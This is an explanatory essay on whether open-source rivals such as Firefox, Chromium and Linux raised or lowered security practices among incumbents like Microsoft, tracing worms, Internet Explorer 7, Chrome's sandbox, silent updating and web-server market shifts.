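# Did open-source challengers raise or lower security norms in past software markets?

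## What would raising or lowering a security norm look like?

Open-source software lets anyone read, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. For decades it has competed with closed commercial products: the Firefox browser with Internet Explorer, Linux with Windows, and MySQL and PostgreSQL with Oracle's database. Companies now cite that history in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July with more than two hundred signatories, states that open-source software has demonstrated that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

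The claim that open-source challengers changed security norms combines the questions of whether open products are more secure than closed ones and whether their arrival changed what closed vendors did. The answers can differ. A very secure open browser could leave the market leader as careless as before, while a mediocre one might still push the leader to fix its flaws.

Researchers have mostly studied products rather than norms. Schryen's *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011) compared 17 widely used open and closed packages by their published flaws and their vendors' fixes. On a ten-point severity scale, the typical flaw scored 5.7 in the open packages and 6.8 in the closed ones, a gap too small to rule out chance in a sample of that size. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than the style of development. That result fits equally well whether open rivals had no influence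 or had already pulled closed vendors up or down to their own level.

### The terms

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) requires more than access to the code. A licence must also let people redistribute the program without a royalty, modify it and distribute the modified version, and it may not exclude any group of people or line of business. The code must come in the form a programmer would prefer to edit, so a vendor cannot comply by publishing a deliberately scrambled version.

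Whether software is open source does not determine its price or who develops it. MySQL's owner sold commercial licences to distributors who wanted to keep their own source code private, whereas Adobe gave Acrobat Reader away but kept its code closed. Some open-source projects take contributions from any volunteer, while others keep to a small, tightly controlled group. Schryen found no difference between these two kinds of project in how their published flaws accumulated over time.

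A vendor is whoever makes and maintains a product, whether a company, a foundation or a group of volunteers. The incumbent is the vendor that holds most of a market when a rival enters, and the challenger is the rival product. These terms depend on market share, not licence, so the incumbent can be open source. *The impact of open source software on the strategic choices of firms* (Jaisingh, See-To and Tam, 2006) puts the market share of Apache, an open-source web server, at nearly 70 per cent, far ahead of Microsoft's closed product.

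A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner does not allow. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) passes reports of flaws between the people who find them and the vendors. Its *Vulnerability* counts design and configuration decisions among the causes, along with programming errors. A program without coding mistakes can therefore be vulnerable because of its default settings.

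A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability, and patch time is the number of days between the vendor learning of the vulnerability and releasing the patch. Whoever finds a vulnerability may tell the vendor, make it public, or sell the information to criminals. The vendor may decide that a patch is not worth the money, or may fear that attackers will use it to find the vulnerability. Patches sometimes introduce new vulnerabilities, which then need patches of their own.

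Disclosure means releasing information about a vulnerability to the public. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a range of options, starting with complete secrecy, which some vendors prefer and which sometimes involves a non-disclosure agreement. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including a working example of the attack, and gives the vendor less than a day's warning or none. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder and the vendor agree on a date and publish together, but the finder may publish alone if they cannot agree. Many open-source projects discuss their flaws in public from the start so that as many people as possible can review them and test the fixes.

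A security norm is a security practice that people expect of every vendor in a market and criticise a vendor for neglecting. A sign that a practice has become a norm is that customers and reviewers start to criticise companies that lack it, whereas adoption by one company is not enough.

### Five practices that outsiders can observe

Security is harder to compare than speed or features, because flaws often stay hidden through testing. In January 2002, a week after Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security first, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) responded with a list of changes that outsiders could check. The same approach works for whole markets. Five practices leave enough public evidence to track over the years: patch time, public advisories, payment for reports, secure defaults, and security review before release.

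Patch time seems the simplest of these measures, and a norm rises when vendors shorten it. But outsiders seldom know when a vendor first heard of a flaw, so they can't tell when to start counting. Even the publication date is uncertain, because the American government's vulnerability database records flaws after a delay of unknown length. For this reason, Schryen measured the share of flaws that vendors had left unpatched instead of counting days. A short patch time can also mean that a vendor skimped on testing.

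An advisory is a notice in which the vendor describes a flaw, the versions it affects, how serious it is and what users should do. More advisories can mean that software has more flaws or that vendors disclose more of them. The government database listed the first ten vulnerabilities in Oracle 10g, a closed-source database, on one day in August 2004, more than six months after the product's release. Schryen thought it reasonable to assume that people had found them much earlier, and that Oracle or the maintainers of the public lists had delayed publication. If a vendor that had been delaying began to publish promptly, its advisory count would jump even if its software had not changed.

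Vendors that pay for reports usually do so through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The 2002 checklist recommended that Microsoft first stop threatening, insulting and belittling independent researchers, and then reward them.

Secure defaults are settings that protect users who change nothing after installation. Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), shows why they matter. It broke in through Microsoft's web server, even on computers that nobody was using as web servers, because Windows had installed the server anyway. Anyone who asked for that web server also received servers for file transfer and for Gopher, an older way of browsing documents. On Unix, a family of operating systems that Linux resembles, users installed servers one at a time, and the servers often ran with only an ordinary user's permissions. Schneier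 on Security recommended both practices to Microsoft. Secure defaults are the easiest of the five practices to observe because checking them takes only a fresh installation.

Security review before release is the hardest norm to observe, because it takes place inside the company. Outsiders depend on announcements, postponed launches and occasional reports from hired reviewers. Gates told his staff that one team had searched its whole product for security problems in December 2001 and that the Windows division would do the same in the following months, but his message gave little indication of how thorough such reviews were.

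A security norm falls when vendors across a market begin to take longer to release fixes, patch flaws without disclosing them, send legal threats to researchers, ship new features turned on by default, and cut security reviews short to meet launch dates.

Lawmakers have since made much of the list mandatory. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of October 2024 requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish information about the flaws they have fixed, ship products in a secure default configuration, and test and review security regularly. Bug bounties remain optional. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Before these duties applied, manufacturers followed such practices mainly because of custom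 and reputation, both of which a rival could influence.

### How a free rival could act on an incumbent

The obvious route is that users leave. An incumbent that loses customers to a safer free product has a reason to become safer, or so one would expect. Jaisingh and colleagues built an economic model of this situation and reached the opposite result. In their model a firm first decides how much to spend on programmers and then sets its price, while a free product of a given quality competes for the same customers. They assume that demand responds in straight lines, so the firm's sales can be written as

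D = a − bp + cQ − dR

where p is the price, Q the quality of the firm's product, R the quality of the free rival, and a, b, c and d are positive constants. The price that brings in the most money is then

p* = (a + cQ − dR) / 2b.

One more unit of quality brings the firm c more sales, each worth p*, so its reward is c × p*. A better free rival (a larger R) reduces that reward by lowering p*. The firm therefore spends less on quality than it would without the rival, and even less as the rival improves.

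The result changes if a second closed firm sells a close substitute. The free product then leaves the two firms a smaller market to compete for, and each may spend more to keep its share. The effect of a challenger could therefore depend on who else is in the market, and may differ between browsers and databases. The model also represents security only loosely. Its "quality" covers new features as well as repairs, the free product does not react to the firm's actions, and customers respond to quality as if they could see it, although buyers can rarely see security.

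Public comparison can put pressure on a vendor even if it has lost no customers. Schryen observed that leaving a flaw unpatched can make economic sense when customers bear most of the cost of a failure and competitors behave the same way. A rival that patches promptly removes the second condition. But which vendor looks worse depends on the measure. Although Schryen counted fewer published vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7 (74) than in Firefox 2 (167), Microsoft had left about two-thirds of its vulnerabilities unpatched (49), compared with about a fifth for Firefox (34).

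An incumbent may also copy a practice simply because it works. Separate installation was common practice on Unix, and companies sold closed versions of Unix long before Linux was a commercial threat, so if Microsoft adopted it, the company was not necessarily learning from open source.

The incumbent can also reuse the challenger's code. Open-source licences permit this, though some require a company that distributes a modified version to release its source as well. The incumbent's product then inherits both the challenger's careful work and its mistakes. A single flaw may end up in products from a dozen vendors, some competitors and some in unrelated businesses.

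The last route is a race to ship, which lowers the norm. A challenger that adds features quickly may push the incumbent to release sooner and test less, and the challenger may do the same in reply. Gates conceded in his 2002 message that Microsoft had made its products attractive by adding features, and told staff to choose security whenever the two conflicted. That instruction is harder to follow when a rival is winning customers with features.

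### What would show cause

If an incumbent improves one of the five practices after an open challenger appears, the timing is only weak evidence that the challenger caused the improvement. An improvement made before the challenger appeared could be a response to it only if the incumbent saw it coming. If vendors with no open rival improved at the same time, something common to all the vendors is the more likely cause.

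Gates's message is good evidence of the incumbent's own reasons for making security a priority, because it went to employees and the press obtained the full text. In the version printed in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), Gates pointed to the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and a run of highly publicised viruses. He also worried that customers would not trust .NET, the company's new platform for online services. He mentioned Linux once, in a list of systems in which people kept finding security problems. A decade later, Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) gave much the same account, tracing the message to the Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You" outbreaks.

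On this evidence, worms are a more likely cause of Microsoft's 2002 turn toward security than open-source rivals. The evidence is not conclusive, since a company has little to gain from crediting a competitor, even in front of its own staff. Microsoft did take Linux seriously. In an internal email that Jaisingh and colleagues quote, its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux and other noncommercial software "a competitive challenge for us and for our entire industry". But he was writing about competition in general, and a vendor can respond to competition with lower prices or more features without changing its security.

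Besides worms, three other forces could produce the same improvements. Large customers can demand them, and Gates wrote of corporations that were slow to move business online because existing systems were not good enough. Government buyers can make security a condition of purchase. Gates's message doesn't mention them, but that doesn't show they had no influence. Independent researchers can pressure vendors by publishing the flaws they find. Each force should have different effects. A worm should lead to changes within months in the product it attacked, a purchasing rule should affect the products that governments buy, and pressure from researchers should lead to faster fixes for published flaws than for flaws known only to the vendor.

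Statistics can separate some of these forces. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws shared by several vendors, some of which competed with each other and some of which worked in different markets. It found that both rivals and non-rivals affected how long a vendor took to patch. Case histories may therefore credit competition for a faster patch when the shared flaw was the cause. An open-source project that shares a flaw with a closed product may speed up the closed vendor's fix without threatening its sales, perhaps because the project's own patch shows attackers where the weakness is.

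### The four markets

The markets to examine for these signs are browsers, operating systems, databases and cryptographic libraries. For the first three, the table gives the versions Schryen compared and their release dates. The challengers had entered these markets earlier. Jaisingh and colleagues cite a 2003 survey in which Linux already held 23 per cent of the enterprise server market, two years before the Debian release listed here. Schryen's sample has no cryptographic library, which is code that other programs call on to encrypt data and check identities. For that market, the table lists OpenSSL, the best-known open library, without a closed counterpart.

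| Market | Incumbent's product | Released | Open challenger | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers | Microsoft Internet Explorer 7 | 18 October 2006 | Mozilla Firefox 2 | 24 October 2006 |
| Operating systems | Microsoft Windows 2000 | 17 February 2000 | Debian Linux 3.1 | 6 June 2005 |
| | Microsoft Windows XP | 25 October 2001 | | |
| Databases | Oracle 10g | 15 January 2004 | PostgreSQL 8 | 19 January 2005 |
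| | IBM DB2 v8 | 26 March 2004 | MySQL 5 | 24 October 2005 |
| Cryptographic libraries | none in the sample | – | OpenSSL | – |

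## Did Firefox and Chrome make Internet Explorer safer?

Microsoft almost stopped developing Internet Explorer after releasing version 6 in August 2001. It had beaten Netscape, the browser that led the early web. In the interview *Dean Hachamovitch*, Lindberg put Internet Explorer's share of use at about 96 per cent in 2002 and reported that Microsoft disbanded the browser team shortly after version 6 came out. According to Directions on Microsoft's *IE7 Updates Security, Features* (2006), this was largely a business decision, since the browser brought in no extra revenue and dominated the market without updates.

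In an online chat on 7 May 2003, Brian Countryman, a programme manager for Internet Explorer, seemed to announce that Microsoft would stop releasing it as a separate product. "IE6 SP1 is the final standalone installation," he wrote, as Neowin's *Internet Explorer's Days Aren't Numbered* quoted him. He explained that further improvements would require changes to Windows, so users would need a newer Windows to get a better version of the browser. When reporters pressed Microsoft, a representative said "Nothing has been decided yet", according to Neowin's *Microsoft's browser play*.

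A few weeks later, the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in *Internet Explorer 7.0* (Joel on Software, 2003) that Firebird, the open-source browser that Mozilla later renamed Firefox, had finally caught up with Internet Explorer. He thought real competition might give Microsoft a reason to improve its browser again, though he expected the company to take a long time to notice. Spolsky wrote this before Microsoft changed course, whereas most claims about Firefox's influence came afterward.

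### The attacks of 2004

Internet Explorer sorted content into security zones. A page from the internet had few powers, while a file on the user's own disk belonged to the Local Machine Zone, where a script could do nearly anything the user could. In June 2004 criminals were exploiting a way to cross from one zone to the other, which the CERT Coordination Center described in *Microsoft Internet Explorer does not properly validate source of redirected frame* (2004). The attacker's page opened a frame, which is a window inside the page, and then a dialog box. While the dialog box was open, the web server redirected the frame to an ordinary help file on the victim's computer. When the box closed, Internet Explorer still treated the frame as part of the attacker's site and let the attacker's script change its contents. Any script the attacker put there then ran with the powers of a local file.

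The American government's computer emergency team warned in *Internet Explorer Update to Disable ADODB.Stream ActiveX Control* that a script used in the attacks researchers named Download.Ject installed software to steal financial information. The CERT Coordination Center listed "Use a different web browser" last among seven countermeasures. It added that some sites would work less well in another browser and that switching would leave Internet Explorer's components inside Windows, where other programs could still use them. Naraine (2004) overstated this advice by reporting it as a government warning to stop using Internet Explorer.

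Even after this, Microsoft stuck to its plan. In July 2004 the browser team held a public chat, and eWeek's *Microsoft Short on Specifics to IE Questions* reported that users pressed the company hard about security. *IE Team chat transcripts* (2004) shows that when asked whether there would be an Internet Explorer 7, a test lead replied that the browser was a component of Windows and that Microsoft shipped it with Windows releases and service packs. Asked about tabs, which Firefox already had, the team made no promises. On 19 July, Directions on Microsoft's *No Standalone Updates on IE Roadmap* (2004) reported that there would be no new version until the next Windows, then expected in 2006 and later named Vista.

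Microsoft was, however, working on Windows XP Service Pack 2, a large free update that it released in August 2004. It locked down the Local Machine Zone, so that scripts there no longer ran by default. It also added a pop-up blocker and an information bar, which replaced some of the dialog boxes that people clicked through without reading. In BetaNews' *Microsoft Windows Exec Talks IE Security*, Gary Schare, a director of Windows product management, said that Microsoft had also removed a whole class of flaws by replacing some of the internal Windows functions that the browser called. For example, he said, a flaw then in the news did not affect Service Pack 2 because the code containing it was gone. These changes took effect without users changing any settings, but users of older versions of Windows got only patches.

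Firefox deserves little credit for the service pack, which came out three months before Firefox 1.0 was released on 9 November 2004. Microsoft's *Gates Details Security-Related Technology Investments and Innovations at RSA Conference 2004* (2004) shows that the service pack was already in beta testing in February, when Internet Explorer had almost the whole market. Early versions of Firefox were available by then, but they had taken too few users to explain so large a project. Internet Explorer's test lead said in the July chat that the team had reviewed the browser's architecture at the start of planning and made security its first priority.

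### Customers or Firefox?

Firefox 1.0 then spread fast. eWeek reported 25 million downloads in 99 days and attributed the growth largely to Internet Explorer's security flaws. Downloads overstate the number of users, since some people try a program once and others download it twice, but surveys of web traffic also showed Firefox gaining. *Beware the Browser Backlash* (Nerney, 2005) cites figures for the United States from the measurement firm WebSideStory, which show Internet Explorer's share falling from nearly 96 per cent in June 2004 to 92 per cent a few weeks after Firefox's launch and 89.9 per cent on 18 February 2005, when Firefox had 5.7 per cent.

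Three days before that last reading, Bill Gates announced Internet Explorer 7 at the RSA Conference, the security industry's yearly meeting. Microsoft's *Gates Highlights Progress on Security, Outlines Next Steps for Continued Innovation* (2005) promised a version for Windows XP with stronger defences against fraudulent sites, malicious software and spyware, and a test release that summer. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Changes Course* (2005) called it a "complete about-face" and said the aim was to prevent defections over security and missing features.

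Microsoft gave a different reason for the decision. Dean Hachamovitch, the head of the browser team, wrote the same day in a post titled *IE7* that customers, analysts and business partners had said Service Pack 2 helped but they wanted more security, sooner, and on Windows XP. Gytis Barzdukas, a director in Microsoft's security business, told Naraine (2005, *IE 7.0 Leaves Windows 2000 Users Out in the Cold*) that customers were evaluating Firefox but that "we can't worry too much about that".

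Commentators mostly disbelieved Gates. Coursey (2004), in *Firefox Is a Worthy Adversary*, had written a week before Firefox 1.0 that competition had "doubtless already energized Microsoft". In 2005, Datamation treated the IE 7 announcement as a counterattack. Both are outsiders' inferences from the order of events, so they add little evidence beyond that order. Redmond Channel Partner's *IE 7.0 Plan Remains Mostly Dark* (2005) reported that observers were split. Some thought Microsoft was trying to slow Firefox's momentum by promising a product early. Others pointed out that Gates had talked about security and left out tabs, the feature Firefox users liked, which suggested that Microsoft was simply admitting to a security problem. Microsoft said that the team was already working on the new version when Gates spoke.

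Better evidence came from an unnamed Microsoft executive quoted in MIT Technology Review's *What's Next for Google* (2005), published in January, before the announcement. He said the company had "effectively disbanded" the browser group after defeating Netscape and had recently rebuilt it. He gave two reasons: Firefox "was starting to gain share", and a better browser would help Microsoft compete in web search. He had no public decision to defend, and he contradicted his employer's line. But he was anonymous, he may not have worked on the browser, and he spoke of "browser enhancements" in general, so his remark does not show that Firefox made the company care more about security. Others also believed search was a motive, and eWeek's *Microsoft Security Leaves Some Users Behind* (2005) noted rumours that Google and Yahoo were about to launch their own browsers.

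The dates help to separate these explanations. The attacks and the official advice came in June 2004, and in July Microsoft was still refusing to make a new version. Between July and February, Microsoft finished the service pack, which freed its programmers, and Internet Explorer lost about six points of market share. Chris Wilson, who had worked on nearly every version of the browser, wrote in *IE and Standards* that he had rejoined the team four months earlier. Readers' comments place the post in March 2005, so he returned at about the time Firefox 1.0 came out. Large companies change their plans slowly, so the June attacks may have had a delayed effect. Still, years of complaints from users had not led Microsoft to make a new browser, and it agreed to make one within months of users having an alternative.

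Microsoft's explanation and its critics' are therefore more compatible than they sound. Customers asked for more security, and Firefox gave Microsoft more reason to act on the request. Schare said nearly as much a year later in BetaNews' *Microsoft Exec Talks IE7, RSS* (2006). He estimated that Firefox had about 10 per cent of users, and said Microsoft's main concern was to improve its software so that the rest "don't feel the need to switch".

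The reversal was also smaller than the headlines implied. Thurrott (2010) pointed out in *Internet Explorer 7 Preview*, written during the 2005 testing, that Microsoft had always intended to put the new browser in Vista. Its new decision was to give the browser to Windows XP owners too, free of charge. They got it on 18 October 2006, only about three months before Vista went on sale to consumers. Firefox therefore most plausibly affected who received Internet Explorer's security improvements. Gates counted more than 170 million distributed copies of Service Pack 2 at the time of his speech, and the owners of those machines no longer had to buy a new version of Windows to get a safer browser.

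### What Internet Explorer 7 changed

The first change was to ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page can use to play a video or open a document. They run as ordinary Windows software with the user's permissions, so a flaw in one could let a web page take over the computer. Windows and other software installed many of these controls, most of which no website ever needed. Internet Explorer 7 turned nearly all of them off until the user approved each one, which reduced the code a malicious page could reach but required an extra click.

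The second was a filter against phishing, in which a criminal imitates a bank's site to collect passwords. The browser looked for suspicious features in the page and could check its address against Microsoft's list of reported frauds. It then warned the user or blocked the page. Firefox 2 was released six days later with a similar filter. Neither vendor could have copied the other in six days, though each had watched the other's test versions for months.

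Protected Mode, the third change, worked only on Vista. Vista gave each running program a level of trust, and a program at a low level could not alter files or settings that belonged to a higher one. Internet Explorer ran at the low level, below an ordinary user without administrator rights, so an attacker who took over the browser could not easily install a program that would start with the computer. Windows XP did not have these levels, so the hundreds of millions of people who kept it went without the strongest of the three protections.

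Internet Explorer 7 was catching up with Firefox on tabs and news feeds, but Firefox had nothing like its Protected Mode. The critics' view that version 7 was mostly catching up, reported in Redmond Channel Partner's *IE7 Off and Running, but Firefox 2.0 Close Behind*, is therefore wrong about security. Microsoft also put pressure on Mozilla. Soon after Gates's announcement, Mozilla told eWeek that it would hire another full-time employee for security work, and its engineering director sidestepped the suggestion that Microsoft's plans had prompted this.

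Microsoft's managers later regretted the five-year gap between Internet Explorer 6 and 7. In his speech at the *Microsoft MIX06 Conference* (2006), Gates admitted that "we waited too long for a browser release" and said that work on the next two versions had begun. CRN's *Gates Offers Mea Culpa For Internet Explorer Development Lag* reported that Hachamovitch, who followed him on stage, said, "We messed up." Two years later, *Ballmer Acknowledges Mistakes, Offers Insights on Roadmap at MIX08* (Schwartz, 2008) quoted Steve Ballmer calling it "a painfully long gap". None of the three men singled out security in these admissions. Hachamovitch had insisted to Lindberg that the five years were not empty, because Service Pack 2 had come out in the middle of them.

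### How Chrome contained a hijacked page

Google released a public test version of Chrome for Windows on 2 September 2008 and the finished version that December. Its designers assumed that a browser would always have flaws, since it must interpret complicated files from strangers. To limit the damage when an attacker found one, they ran risky code in a sandbox, which gave it almost no permissions.

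1. Chrome starts a separate process, a running program with its own memory, to turn a page's code into the picture on the screen. It has Windows remove nearly all of that process's permissions before the page loads.
2. A malicious page exploits a flaw, say in the code that decodes images, and takes over the process.
3. The attacker's code tries to open the user's documents or install a program. Windows checks the permissions of the process and refuses.
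4. The code can still send messages to the main browser process, which has normal permissions. That process accepts only certain requests, such as fetching a web address or displaying an image.
5. To go further, the attacker needs a second flaw, either in the main process or in Windows. Without one, the code is gone when the user closes the page.

Protected Mode mainly stopped a hijacked browser from changing things, but the browser could still read many of the user's files and send them away. Chrome's sandbox blocked reading too. It also worked on Windows XP, because most of its protection came from older Windows features, and it added Vista's trust levels where available.

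Chrome's sandbox had weaknesses. In 2008, plug-ins such as Adobe's Flash ran outside it, and attackers turned to them. Pages from different sites could also share a process, so a hijacked page might read another site's data, such as an open email account, without leaving the sandbox. Google fixed most of the second weakness in 2018 by giving each site its own process on desktop computers.

### How silent updating shortens exposure

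A patch protects users only once they install it. If a vendor takes ten days to write a patch and a typical user takes thirty days to install it, that user is exposed for forty days after the vendor learns of the flaw. Halving the vendor's time would cut the exposure by five days, while installing the patch within a day would cut it by twenty-nine. The days after release are often more dangerous, since attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

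Chrome checked for a new version every few hours, downloaded it in the background and installed it beside the old one. The new version started the next time the user opened the browser. Chrome updated without asking the user, and because it was normally installed in the user's own folder, it didn't need an administrator's password. The weakness was that updates took effect only after a restart, so someone who left the browser open for weeks kept running the old code.

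Microsoft was less backward on updates than people tend to assume. Its Windows Update service already delivered monthly patches for Internet Explorer, and in his 2005 speech Gates reported a 400 per cent rise during 2004 in the number of computers updating automatically. But Microsoft did not move people to new versions of the browser without asking, so many stayed on version 6 long after safer ones existed. Companies were part of the reason. At the 2006 conference an audience member asked Microsoft not to ship a browser every year, because he could not cope with it, and Hachamovitch told Lindberg that some customers' billing ran on old web pages that a new browser might break. Silent updating takes away users' choice of whether to upgrade, and a bad update reaches everybody at once.

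### Who shipped first

The table shows when each vendor first offered three protections as standard in a finished release. Public test versions came earlier, and those of Internet Explorer 8 were already running pages in separate processes in 2008, before Chrome appeared.

| Protection | Microsoft | Google | Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages run with reduced permissions | January 2007, on Vista only (Internet Explorer 7) | December 2008 (Chrome 1) | November 2016, on Windows (Firefox 50) |
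| Web pages run in a separate process from the browser's controls | March 2009 (Internet Explorer 8) | December 2008 (Chrome 1) | August 2016 (Firefox 48) |
| New versions install without asking | January 2012, in stages | December 2008 (Chrome 1) | 2012 |

Microsoft, the incumbent, was the first to sandbox its browser, and Mozilla, the original open-source challenger, was the last, almost ten years later. Microsoft owned the operating system, so it could build Vista's trust levels and a browser that used them at the same time. Mozilla's own design decision slowed it down. Firefox let add-ons, the extensions that attracted many of its users, reach deep into the browser. A great many of them assumed that everything ran in one process, so splitting Firefox into several processes meant breaking them. Openness did eventually help Mozilla, which built its Windows sandbox with code that Google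 had published.

Microsoft cannot have got the idea of sandboxing from Firefox. It cannot have got it from Chrome either, because it shipped a sandbox nearly two years before Google did. Chrome's sandbox was stricter, though, and reached more people because it ran on XP. Microsoft tightened its sandbox in 2012, with Internet Explorer 10. The case for Chrome's influence is stronger for silent updating. Microsoft started moving users automatically to the latest Internet Explorer in January 2012. By then Chrome had updated silently for more than three years and was taking users from Microsoft every month. This argument again rests on timing, with no statement from inside Microsoft to support it.

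### Was Chrome an open challenger?

Chrome is a closed product made mostly from open code. Google publishes that code as Chromium, under a licence that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, then adds closed components and its own brand to make Chrome. Google's employees wrote most of Chromium and decide what goes into it, but the part that draws web pages came from WebKit, which Apple had developed from an engine written by volunteers for Linux desktops.

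Open code explains some of Chrome's effect on security, but Google's money explains a good deal more. Open code let Google enter the market quickly, let outsiders inspect the sandbox, and let Mozilla reuse it. Google's money paid for a large team of security engineers and an update service for hundreds of millions of computers. Google could also advertise Chrome on the most visited page on the web and give it away, because its income came from search advertising. Mozilla could not match this, and for years most of its own income came from Google, which paid to be Firefox's default search engine. Chrome is thus weak evidence about the effect of open-source challengers. A rich company with closed code could have applied much of the same pressure, and Chrome's speed alone would have made it a formidable rival.

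Security was probably not the main reason Internet Explorer lost. When Microsoft decided to drop the name in 2015, experts in The Independent's *Microsoft kills off Internet Explorer in move to regain a stake* (2015) blamed the browser's flaws less than the company's failure to adapt to browsing on phones. By then Chrome had between 41 and 60 per cent of browser use, depending on the source.

### Microsoft adopts the challenger's engine

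In 2015 Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which dropped ActiveX and confined web pages more tightly. Edge still used Microsoft's own engine and won few users. In December 2018 Microsoft announced that it would rebuild Edge on Chromium, and it released the new version in January 2020. Slivka, who had started the Internet Explorer team in the 1990s, concluded in *6/15/2022* (2021) that "Microsoft web browsing technology was dead". Microsoft retired Internet Explorer on 15 June 2022, though Edge can still open old company websites with the Internet Explorer engine.

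An open rival made Microsoft's browser safer most directly when Microsoft replaced Edge's engine with Chromium's. Along with the engine, Edge gained Chrome's sandbox and ongoing fixes, and Chromium's licence lets Microsoft keep Edge closed-source. Microsoft gave compatibility with websites as its main reason for the change.

Many other products now depend on the same engine. Opera adopted it in 2013, and Brave, Vivaldi, Samsung's browser and the AI browsers that OpenAI and Perplexity launched in 2025 also use it. Many desktop programs, including Slack and Microsoft's code editor, use it too because they are built with Electron, a toolkit that packages a copy of Chromium with each program. Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko are the only other widely used engines.

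When Google's engineers fix a flaw in Chromium, all of these products can use the fix for free, but each stays vulnerable until its vendor ships it. The fix is usually visible in the public code before then, so attackers can study it and target the products that are slowest to update. Edge tends to follow Chrome within days, but an Electron app may carry an old copy of the engine for months.

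## Did open-source operating systems change how rivals secured theirs?

Linux worried Microsoft years before Firefox did. Valloppillil's *Halloween Document I* (1998) is an internal Microsoft strategy memo written in August. The programmer Eric Raymond obtained it and published it that autumn. Microsoft confirmed that it was genuine but dismissed it as an engineering study. Valloppillil warned that open-source software posed "a direct, short-term revenue and platform threat", above all on servers, the computers that run websites, email and shared storage. He thought Linux was unlikely to threaten Windows on the desktop.

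He was partly worried about reliability, writing that Linux advocates were making an increasingly credible case that it was at least as robust as commercial software. He gave the example of the "teardrop" attack, which crashed computers by sending them malformed network traffic. UUNET, a large internet provider, had a patch running on its Linux machines within 24 hours of the first public attack. He added that the evidence for the quality of open code was still anecdotal. Raymond replied in his annotations by citing an academic test of Unix utilities. The failure rates were 15 to 43 per cent on commercial versions of Unix, 9 per cent on Linux and 7 per cent for the free GNU tools. The test did not cover Windows.

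Valloppillil's proposals had little to do with security. He suggested competing with Linux as Microsoft already competed with Unix, and adding features to the internet's shared protocols so that free programs would struggle to keep up. He also suggested licensing the Windows NT source code to universities and some partners, so that more people could look for bugs. In January 2003, Microsoft began letting governments inspect Windows source code through its Government Security Program, at a time when several of them were considering Linux. The program looks like a response to Linux, though governments could not change or share the code.

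Microsoft had a security team before the worms of 2001. In *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (2000), Howard described a central group that trained developers and helped them build and test safer products. But the group was too small. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Howard recalled that product teams kept asking the same basic questions and that the approach could not scale to the whole company.

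### Code Red, Nimda and the advice to leave

Code Red began to spread in July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Server (IIS). Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Each infected machine tried to infect others at random internet addresses. In the first version, every copy generated the same list of addresses, so they all tried the same targets. On 19 July a variant appeared that gave each copy a different list. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 computers infected in less than 14 hours. They cited an estimate that Code Red and its later strains cost more than $2.6 billion.

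Nimda followed in September. According to CERT/CC (2001), it could arrive as an email attachment or infect the computers of people who browsed a website on an infected server. It also broke into IIS servers directly, sometimes through back doors that earlier worms had left.

Within days John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advised companies hit by both worms to look immediately for alternatives to IIS, such as Apache, which is open source, and iPlanet, which was closed. *Gartner: Consider Dumping IIS* (Bekker, 2001) reported his complaint that patches for IIS arrived "almost weekly", which made a cheap server expensive to run. He conceded that the rivals had flaws too, but thought their security records were much better, according to *Abandon IIS?* (Cherry, 2001).

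Few customers took the advice. Netcraft, a British firm that surveys web servers, found that about 150,000 IIS sites had disappeared from the internet by September. *Netcraft Web server survey September* (Smith, 2001) reported Netcraft's finding that only about 2,000 of the 80,000 addresses involved now ran a competing server. Most of the others had shut down or hidden behind a firewall. A month later, *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey* (Prettejohn, 2001) reported that 131,417 sites had moved from IIS to another server, mostly Apache. Those sites were roughly 1.5 per cent of the 8.9 million or so that Microsoft hosted in September, and its total still rose. Microsoft's share of active sites fell from 30.0 per cent in September to 26.4 per cent in November. Netcraft (2001) attributed the November drop mainly to Homestead, a hosting company that had shut off many of its free sites. By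 the end of the year, IIS had 30.75 per cent of the market, according to Baseline (2002).

Customers mostly patched instead. Netcraft tested IIS sites that handled encrypted transactions, and in June more than 60 per cent had a flaw that let an outsider run commands on the server. The share vulnerable to Code Red fell from 34.7 per cent in July to 2.0 per cent in August, but about one site in ten still had a back door in October.

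Apache's owners had made no effort to win over IIS users, but its closed-source rivals had. iPlanet offered them discounts, and Zeus, a British company, advertised its security record. Prettejohn also relayed another competitor's marketing claim that IBM and HP banned IIS from their internet-facing networks. The claim held up for IBM, where only three of several hundred sites ran IIS, but not for HP.

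Linux did not set a good example of safe defaults at the time. In January 2001 the Ramen worm spread among Red Hat Linux machines through flaws in services that many owners did not know were running. A typical Linux server was a smaller target than a Windows one, but its vendor could be just as careless about which services it turned on by default.

### Why Microsoft stopped work

Cherry (2001) reported in *Get Secure, Stay Secure* that the Windows division reviewed its security tools and held conference calls with important customers in the two weeks after Nimda. Howard recalled that in October the team building .NET found enough security bugs that it paused development, trained everyone and searched for more. In December he spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates and left him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, the manual he had co-written. Gates's Trustworthy Computing memo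 followed in January 2002.

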